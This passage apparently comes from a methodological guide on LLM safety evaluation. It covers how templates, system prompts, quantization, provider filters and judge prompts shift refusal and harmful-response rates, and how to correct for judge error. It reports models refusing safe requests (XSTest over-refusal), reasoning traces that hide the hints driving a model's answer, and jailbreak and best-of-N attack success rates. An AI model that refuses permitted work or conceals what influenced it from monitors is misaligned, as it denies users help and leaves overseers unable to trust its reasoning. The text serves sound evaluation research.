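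The 30-point drop without a system message is far too large to be chance. Surprisingly, leaving out a bland instruction to be helpful made the model look much safer, and *Position* doesn't explain why. It treats the run as a warning to include a system prompt where the developer calls for one, and excludes the run from the 71 to 85 percent range it gives for reasonable configurations.

A second experiment changed a single token. Llama-2-7b-chat begins every response with a whitespace token, but the software does not add one to the text that the search compares with the response. With the whitespace handled correctly, the search succeeded on 91 percent of the same 100 requests. Without it, the comparison was off by one token and the rate was 63 percent. This is a coding error rather than an inherited default, but it is just as hard to notice. The whitespace disappears when software turns tokens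 back into text, so a printed response looks the same either way.

### What a system prompt changes

The best-known case of a default system prompt distorting a safety result involves the prompt that Meta originally recommended for Llama 2. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. They tested Llama 2 70B with and without Meta's prompt, and a Mistral model with and without a safety prompt. They used greedy decoding and labelled all the responses by hand.

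| Model and prompt | Safe requests: full refusal | Safe: partial refusal | Unsafe requests: full refusal | Unsafe: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |

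About half of Llama 2's apparent over-refusal came from the default prompt, and the rest came from the model itself. Meta withdrew the prompt after this and other criticism. An experimenter who sent only the unsafe requests would have missed the prompt's effect entirely, because Llama 2 never fully complied with one, with or without the prompt. With Mistral, the same experimenter would have seen a large improvement in safety but missed the increase in refusals of safe requests.

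Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether this pattern holds more generally. They gave 13 models 72 system prompts and used two measures from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

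H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means the model refuses both kinds of request more often.

System prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with an average d′ (about 2.37), that shift raises refusals from 74 to 81 percent of unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 percent of safe ones. More explicit instructions also lowered c but had no reliable effect on d′. So when a new system prompt raises the refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests, the model has most likely become more reluctant to answer in general.

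These averages are more reliable than the figures for individual leading models, three of which answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. The judge, a small Llama model, matched a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of 27 responses that offered a safe alternative. Testing a model with no system prompt is also difficult. Gupta and Tanwisuth left out the system message in the comparison condition, but the standard templates of two of their models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, insert default text in its place. The analysis of d′ and c excluded this condition, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

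Some claims hold when the template changes. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models became easier to attack after training to imitate a larger model on chat-formatted data. When the test was repeated without the chat format, the size of the effect changed, but attacks still succeeded more often than on the original models in all three model families and on both benchmarks. Claims that a model lacks something are more fragile, and a template change has exposed knowledge that training had supposedly removed.

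### Numerical precision

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory and lets a large model run on cheaper hardware. According to earlier work summarised in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization can weaken or strengthen refusal, so an experimenter can't correct for its effect by assuming it goes one way.

Lowering a model's numerical precision can weaken its safety behaviour even when it still performs well on ordinary tests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable accuracy on medical questions of the five models tested, yet its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent at 4 bits. Differences between models were much larger, with refusal rates from 10.2 to 74.9 percent at 16 bits. A change in precision could therefore easily reverse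 the ranking of two models with similar refusal rates, though it is unlikely to reverse the ranking of the models with the highest and lowest rates.

Serving software can also round the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already processed. This setting is separate from the precision of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 520 harmful requests at several levels of cache precision.

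| Refusal rate | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 6.5% |

At 8 bits almost nothing changed, and at 2 bits refusal collapsed. At 4 bits, Mixtral refused as many requests as it had at 16 bits, but they weren't all the same requests. It complied with 10.6 percent of those it had refused at 16 bits and refused an equal number of others. Some of these changes may be the run-to-run variation that Larsen found even under greedy decoding, but that probably doesn't explain most of them, since only 3.2 percent of refusals flipped at 8 bits. Equal totals are therefore poor evidence that two precisions are interchangeable, particularly for an experiment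 that studies individual requests.

Default settings can also cause precision to vary within one experiment. Gupta and Tanwisuth loaded six of the open models at the default precision of their published files, which was 8 bits for one Qwen model and 16 for an Nvidia model. This is reasonable if people run the models that way, but it means comparing published files rather than model designs.

### Filters outside the model

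Many providers run separate classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, or a response before it reaches the user. Microsoft applies such filters by default to the OpenAI text models on its Azure cloud service. They screen prompts and responses for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold at medium severity. They also screen prompts for attempts to defeat safeguards. A team that tests a model through Azure on the default settings therefore measures the model and the filters together. Microsoft trained and tested the four content filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so an apparent difference in a model's safety between languages could come from the filters.

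In 2024, Google's safety filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings*. An old script that doesn't set the filters can therefore produce more harmful responses from a new model partly because the filters are off. The same threshold can also filter differently across Google's services. The Gemini interface blocks by probability alone, whereas the cloud service described in Google's *Safety and content filters* also uses severity by default.

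Other protections cannot be turned off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Gemini's built-in protections cover, and safety experiments often study the last two.

A blocked request typically returns an error, and code written to handle ordinary failures may silently drop it. Suppose a provider blocks 200 of 1,000 harmful requests and the model gives 80 harmful responses to the rest. The harmful-response rate is 8 percent if blocked requests count as safe and 10 percent if the experimenter excludes them. The 8 percent figure describes the product, while the 10 percent figure describes the model only on requests that the filter let through, which are probably milder.

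### Checks before the full run

For an open model, the experimenter should print the exact token sequence for one request, using the experiment's own code path. The printout should include the token IDs as well as the text, because whitespace can be hard to see in the text. It will show any inserted date or system prompt, and any duplicated opening marker. Duplication can occur when code applies the template and converts the text to tokens in separate steps. Hugging Face recommends doing both in one step. The sequence should normally end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, since without it some models continue the user's message instead of answering. *Position* also compares the first tokens of a real response with those the attack code expects. Saving the template file with the results preserves the version used in case the template is later updated.

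If the printout shows an unwanted default, leaving out the system message won't remove it. With the Qwen 2 template, an empty system message removes the default sentence but keeps the markers that surround it. Removing those markers, or Llama's date lines, requires editing the template. Experimenters usually can't see the full sequence a hosted model receives. They can use Willison's question about the date as a quick test for hidden text, and they can at least record the day of each run and the exact model name.

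The log should also record which filters were active and their thresholds, along with each request's error code and stop reason. Microsoft suggests confirming that a filter is active by sending one prompt that should trigger it. Blocked requests need their own category in the results so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them.

About 100 requests are enough for a precision check. Running each one at both the published precision and the one used in the experiment, then comparing the two outputs for each request, will reveal changes that cancel out overall, as they did with Mixtral. Repeating one of the two runs shows how much the outputs vary when the precision stays the same.

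Finally, the experimenter should run the main comparison with and without the system prompt, on safe requests as well as harmful ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) is a good example. It tested a model before and after safety training, each time with no system prompt, a generic one and its own safety prompt. The safety prompt reduced compliance even in the untrained model. If the study had compared only the trained model with the safety prompt to the untrained model without it, training would have appeared to cause an improvement that came partly from the prompt. The study also ran XSTest on the same models to check whether they refused safe requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

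## Choosing the judge and wording its instructions

Experimenters often take the judge and its instructions from benchmark code, and so adopt a definition of harm and a tendency to make certain mistakes. Both affect the harmful-response rate. An experimenter can estimate how often the judge makes mistakes and correct the rate for them. But two judges that use different definitions may disagree without either being mistaken, so the experimenter has to decide which definition fits the claim.

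### What each kind of judge gets wrong

The simplest judge, a keyword list, labels a response as compliance unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is free to run and always gives the same text the same label. But it counts refusals in unlisted words as compliance, and an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. It also doesn't distinguish harmful answers from useless ones.

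A trained classifier recognises refusals in many wordings, but its accuracy depends on how closely the new responses resemble its training data. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that a generic refusal classifier may not recognise how a particular application refuses, and may need further training on that application's responses. A language-model judge is more flexible because the experimenter can write down what counts as harm.

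Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. The share of matching labels can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two judges each call 90 percent of responses harmless but choose them at random, they still agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_o and p_e are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

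Keyword lists detect refusals much more accurately in some experiments than in others. On responses to XSTest, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a keyword list agreed with the human consensus on 90.0 percent of labels (κ = 0.80), and that a trained classifier, WildGuard, agreed on 96.3 percent (κ = 0.93). The human annotators agreed with each other on 89.7 to 95.3 percent, so even the keyword list was close to human reliability. A keyword list did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, in which Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked models to design toxins. It was right 77.5 percent of the time (κ = 0.54) and missed 41 of 94 refusals, which would make a cautious model look far more compliant than it was. A trained judge was right 90.0 percent of the time (κ = 0.80), which is about the level of agreement between people (κ = 0.81).

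Partial refusals are hard for every kind of judge to classify because even people disagree about them. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed 97 percent of the time on refusals, 79 percent on compliance and only 49 percent on partial refusals. Refusals made up 86 percent of the sample, so a high overall agreement rate would have hidden the disagreement about partial refusals.

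Language-model judges often overrate the harm of responses that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and metrics on more than 3,500 pairs of requests and responses. It counted a response as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Language-model judges tended to rate empty affirmations as harmful even when instructed to treat them as harmless, and they also had trouble with irrelevant replies. ROUGE and METEOR, two older metrics that measure word overlap with a reference answer, ranked harmful responses above harmless ones more reliably. But few experimenters could use them, because they need a harmful reference answer for every request.

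Yang and colleagues also show how much published judge prompts differ in what they count as harm. One has the judge check whether the content is free from harm, illegality and unethical behaviour in general. Another counts a response as harmful only if it gives specific details that address the request, so a response that only begins with "Sure" is safe. A response that encourages tax fraud without explaining how to commit it would probably count as harmful under the first prompt and safe under the second.

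A judge that only reads text can't detect some harms. Quan and colleagues used specialised software to check whether the protein sequences that models wrote were biologically plausible and probably toxic. The best language-model judge detected only 17.5 percent of the sequences that the software flagged. The software's flags are predictions that no laboratory has tested, but they are at least based on the sequence itself. For this kind of request, better instructions are unlikely to make up for the judge's lack of knowledge.

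### Twelve wordings of one judge prompt

Zhang measured how much the judge prompt matters when everything else stays the same. Six target models each responded once, at a temperature of 0, to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench's standard text set. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled every response under 12 different prompts, producing about 28,800 labels.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Six were "atomic", meaning that the judge had to split the response into claims and assess each one. The other six were "holistic" and required a single assessment against a rubric. Half of each group gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert, and the rest used neutral language. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

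| Harmful-response rate (%) | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, expert, wording 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Atomic, expert, wording 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Atomic, expert, wording 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Atomic, neutral, wording 1 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
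| Atomic, neutral, wording 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Atomic, neutral, wording 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Holistic, expert, wording 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Holistic, expert, wording 2 | 23.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Holistic, expert, wording 3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Holistic, neutral, wording 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
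| Holistic, neutral, wording 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Holistic, neutral, wording 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest minus lowest (points) | 24.2 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

When DeepSeek V3 judged the same responses under different prompts, its rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Most of that range came from rewording, which alone moved the rate by 20.1 points among the three atomic prompts with an expert role. Deliberate changes to the prompt's format and role had smaller effects. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 13.6 percent for holistic prompts and 10.7 percent for atomic ones, and 12.9 percent for neutral prompts and 11.4 percent for expert ones.

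DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3 percent under a holistic prompt that opens with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5 percent under one that opens with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The difference between these sentences looks trivial, and it may not be the whole cause of the gap. Wording 3 gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations, although the four opening sentences have little in common. If chance determined which wording was strictest in each combination, the same number would be strictest in all four only once in 27 times. The third wordings may therefore share something else, perhaps in the message that presents the request and response to the judge.

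The ranking of the models was more stable than the rates. Zhang compared the rankings from each pair of prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two prompts. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt and MiniMax M2 as the safest, with one tie. In the middle, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the first atomic expert prompt (7.9 against 5.8 percent) but safer under the first holistic expert prompt (15.0 against 16.8). When Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times, the order of those two models depended on the prompt in 84 percent of the draws. The order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in 52 percent of the draws, so MiniMax M2's lead over GPT-4.1 was also less secure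 than the table suggests.

Copyright requests drove much of the effect. Their harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4 and harassment did not move at all. The large copyright swing makes sense because it's debatable whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so its swing alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. The headline figure of 24 points is far too pessimistic for an experiment on chemical and biological weapons, where the swing was 4.3 points.

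The experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 prompts is most accurate. It also used only one response per request and one benchmark, and the judge was one of the six target models. Zhang left out the 4.6 percent of labels that the software couldn't read. A check in the appendix suggests that leaving them out made little difference, but the check's figures closely match those from a separate experiment with three judge models, so it may not apply to the main experiment.

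In that separate experiment, the average rate was 14.2 percent with GLM-5 as the judge, compared with 7.9 percent with Sonnet and 8.6 percent with MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received all the third wordings, which had also produced high rates with Sonnet as the judge. It is therefore unclear whether GLM-5's higher average came from a stricter model or a stricter prompt.

A judge that is sensitive to wording can still agree well with people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used the same judge model with its own instructions and reports a kappa of 0.86 with human labels on whether a response gave unsafe help. This shows that at least one wording works well on at least one set of requests, but an experimenter who copies a prompt without checking it cannot know whether that prompt does too.

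### When two judges measure different things

Safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which only works if those steps show what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

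*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three judges to the same 10,276 reasoning traces. The traces came from 12 open models, all in cases where the model had changed its answer to match a hint. A list of 38 keyword patterns gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. A pipeline that used the same patterns, then sent any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, used alone, gave 69.7 percent.

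The overall gap of 13 points between the pipeline and Sonnet conceals much larger differences between types of hint.

| Type of hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Gap (points) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: an expert favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model chose it before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata: tags in the question contain it | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
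| Unethical: it comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader: the marking software expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 0.42 |

(The table leaves out the keyword patterns because Young's figures for them by type of hint average about 82 percent, which doesn't fit the overall 74.4.)

The sycophancy row shows why kappa is useful. The pipeline and Sonnet gave the same label to 56.5 percent of these traces, but chance alone would produce 53.7 percent agreement because the pipeline accepted almost every trace and Sonnet accepted about half. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06. Of the 885 disagreements, 883 were traces that the pipeline accepted and Sonnet rejected.

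Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that B is correct. The keyword patterns accept the trace because it mentions the professor's hint. Sonnet has to judge whether the answer depended on the hint according to the reasoning, and it rejects the trace because the reasoning contains an independent calculation. Each label is correct under its own definition, so much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions, and more accurate labeling would not remove that part.

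The pipeline mixes the two definitions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same data, reports that the panel received the same question about dependence as Sonnet, but only for traces that the keywords had not already accepted. A positive label from the pipeline therefore means that the trace either mentions the hint or, in the panel's view, depends on it. Some of the disagreement must also be ordinary error. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so it would miss any later admission. With metadata hints, Sonnet accepted vague phrases such as a reference to the "expected format", which may not have meant the hint. Young had no human labels to settle such cases.

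The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9 percent, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A researcher who used only the pipeline could have recommended Qwen3.5-27B as the easiest model to monitor.

Different definitions of acknowledgement may also explain part of a conflict with earlier work. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time, while Young found 74.8 percent with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8 percent with the pipeline. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the Sonnet judge used a broader definition. Nobody has rerun the comparison changing only one of these factors, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

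The text the judge receives is also a setting. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A company that monitors the reasoning and a user who sees only the answer would reach opposite conclusions about how open that model is.

The right definition depends on the claim. If a monitor only has to notice that a suspicious hint was present, it is enough for the reasoning to mention the hint. To claim that the reasoning gives the true cause of an answer, an experimenter needs a judge that checks whether the reasoning presents the answer as depending on the hint. Even that judge can't confirm the true cause, because it can only assess what the text presents as the cause.

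### Checking judges against people

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses, but attacks can produce strange ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit of judges under attack conditions. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and kept the responses that the StrongREJECT classifier flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437, or 22 percent, to be harmful. Their standard favoured the classifier, since they counted partial compliance and instructions that would not work in practice as harmful.

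The researchers then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a sample in which half the responses were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Changing the cutoffs on their scores did not solve the problem. On several requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so a majority vote would also have been wrong.

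The audit included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so it contained few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Judges may perform better on a full range of responses. The audit also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it didn't flag.

Suspicious cases matter most in research on attacks, where they are counted as successes. One attack, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags just one response. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate. When the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, best-of-N fell to last place. Much of its apparent advantage had come from giving the judge more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

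Multiplying by precision may overcorrect when a request has several flagged responses, since only one has to be truly harmful. With a precision of 22 percent, at least one of ten independent flagged responses would be harmful about 92 percent of the time. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Attacks that use a judge's scores to improve their prompts can end up exploiting that judge's mistakes, so their final evaluation needs a different judge and preferably some human labels.

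A judge's error rates can also change with the style of the response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as stories, news reports and bulleted lists. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not changed how harmful the responses were. Stories caused several judges to miss more harmful responses, while news reports had mixed effects and bullet points slightly improved accuracy.

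| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Same, as stories | False alarms, original | Same, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each response counts for 2 percentage points, so Llama Guard's changes reflect only one to three responses. The HarmBench classifier's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is harder to attribute to chance. This matters for any experiment that compares two models with different writing styles, or one model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a model's writing more literary, the HarmBench classifier's results may show an improvement in safety that did not happen.

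### Whether judges apply the definition they receive

Experimenters who write a definition of harm into the judge prompt assume that the judge will apply it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this assumption with 13 judges, mostly by asking them to label user requests as safe or unsafe. Removing the definition changed average accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. The judges had already learned a similar definition of safety in training, so their high accuracy was not evidence that they had used the one in the prompt.

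Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition. One version counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the labels, but the judges changed only about 5 percent on average. Most judges correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, which suggests that they could follow new instructions when these didn't conflict with what they had learned about safety. However, Claude models and a small Cohere model misjudged 15 to 45 percent of the requests that are dangerous in the ordinary sense but harmless under the ball-sports rule.

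Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", without mentioning safety, more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed as they should. The definitions were otherwise the same, so the judges had evidently understood them. The word "unsafe" seems to have made them fall back on the idea of safety they learned in training.

Alloula and colleagues cite another study in which some judges did adapt when the definition became more lenient, though it tested only four judges and one change to the definition. They also cite a study in which the best judges performed better without any instructions.

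Many labels changed in Zhang's results even though the definition stayed the same, whereas few changed when Alloula and colleagues changed the definition. Both results would make sense if small changes in wording could make a judge stricter or more lenient on borderline cases, such as copyright, but no change to the prompt affected its labels for requests it treats as plainly safe or unsafe. Nobody has tested this directly. If it's right, experimenters have the least control over the judge where their definition departs from the usual one.

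### Writing and testing a judge prompt

A judge prompt should follow from the claim being tested, specifying whether to look for refusal, harmful content or usable help, and in which part of the response. It should also include rules for difficult cases, so that these decisions aren't left to the judge. In an experiment on refusal, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an evasive reply with no substance as a refusal, as well as an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the actionable details. If the model responds to a harmless but incomplete request by asking for the missing text, the label is "ambiguous". Before applying these rules to the full set, the researchers tried them on 100 responses and read the judge's explanations.

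A quick way to check whether the definition has any effect is to run the judge on the same sample without it. If almost no labels change, they may reflect the judge's default notion of harm instead of the definition, and the experimenter can try neutral class names. Testing two or three alternative wordings, written before anyone has seen the results, will show how much the rate depends on phrasing. The judge's temperature should be 0 if the interface allows it, since Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to identical responses at a temperature of 1.0.

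These tests can show that a judge is unstable, but checking its accuracy requires human labels. The labelled sample should include responses from every target model and condition, both those the judge flagged and those it passed. Two people should independently label at least part of the sample. If they can't agree, researchers should revise the definition before they adjust the judge.

### Correcting for known error rates

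Once people have labelled a sample, the experimenter can estimate two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If θ is the true harmful-response rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the harm that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recounts:

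θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 24 percent of responses as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75, or 12 percent, half the flagged rate. To check this, suppose 120 of 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge flags 108 of them and 15 percent of the 880 harmless ones, or 132, for a total of 240. More than half of its flags are false alarms, although it classifies about 86 percent of the responses correctly.

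Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge produces too high a rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low a rate when it is above that threshold. For the judge in the example, the threshold is 60 percent. Most safety experiments find much lower rates, so a judge like this one will usually make harm look more common than it is.

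The corrected rate also needs a wider confidence interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. The variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n responses, q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ harmful ones. With 1,000 responses in the experiment and 100 human-labelled responses of each kind, the 95 percent interval around 12 percent runs from about 3 to 21. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Labelling 400 harmless responses instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 6 to 18, whereas more harmful ones would hardly help. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label is worth collecting, and they provide a slightly adjusted interval that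 works better with small samples.

Sometimes it's better to do without the judge. If people labelled 200 random responses from the target model and found 12 percent harmful, the interval for the harmful rate would be about 7.5 to 16.5 percent, compared with 3 to 21 percent using the judge and the same number of human labels. The judge becomes worthwhile if its specificity is much higher, or if many experiments can use the same calibration labels.

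### When the correction fails

Reusing calibration labels is only safe if the judge's error rates are the same everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a study of peer review. It uses 164 human-labelled pairs of items to estimate the judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) at recognising similar pairs. It then applies those estimates to 65,704 pairs, stating the assumption that both rates are constant across all of them.

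The story experiment by Eiras and colleagues shows what can happen when that assumption is false. The HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.78 on the original responses, but 0.64 and 0.86 on stories. If a model that writes in a narrative style gives harmful responses 20 percent of the time, the classifier will report 24 percent. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the original responses gives 3 percent, so the correction increases the error from 4 points to 17.

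Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to judge errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the correction for these errors on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, that deficit grew to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

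This happens because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell the two classes apart, so a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. In the biology test, J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. If J is low or clearly differs between models, the claim should be weaker.

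Another method, called PPI++, copes better with a weak judge. It starts from the human-labelled harmful-response rate in a random sample of the target model's own responses, and adjusts it by how much the judge's rate on the full set differs from its rate on that sample:

θ = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight, λ, that shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's errors. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model.

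Very low rates are hard to measure even with a good judge. If the observed rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative number. With the error rates from the worked example, an observed rate of 10 percent becomes −7 percent. A slightly negative result may be chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the judge's specificity was different in the calibration sample. If a model gives harmful responses 1 percent of the time, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 will produce about two false alarms for every harmful response. The experimenter would then do better to have people read every flagged response.

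A judge that flags nothing creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a commercial AI system and, on one batch, gave a failure rate of 0 percent. If the specificity is 1, the formula converts an observed rate of zero into an estimated true rate of zero at any sensitivity, so the correction can't reveal what the judge missed. If the sensitivity is known, we can still calculate an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if the judge flags none of 1,000 responses, its underlying flag rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Dividing by a sensitivity of 0.2 gives an upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the true rate.

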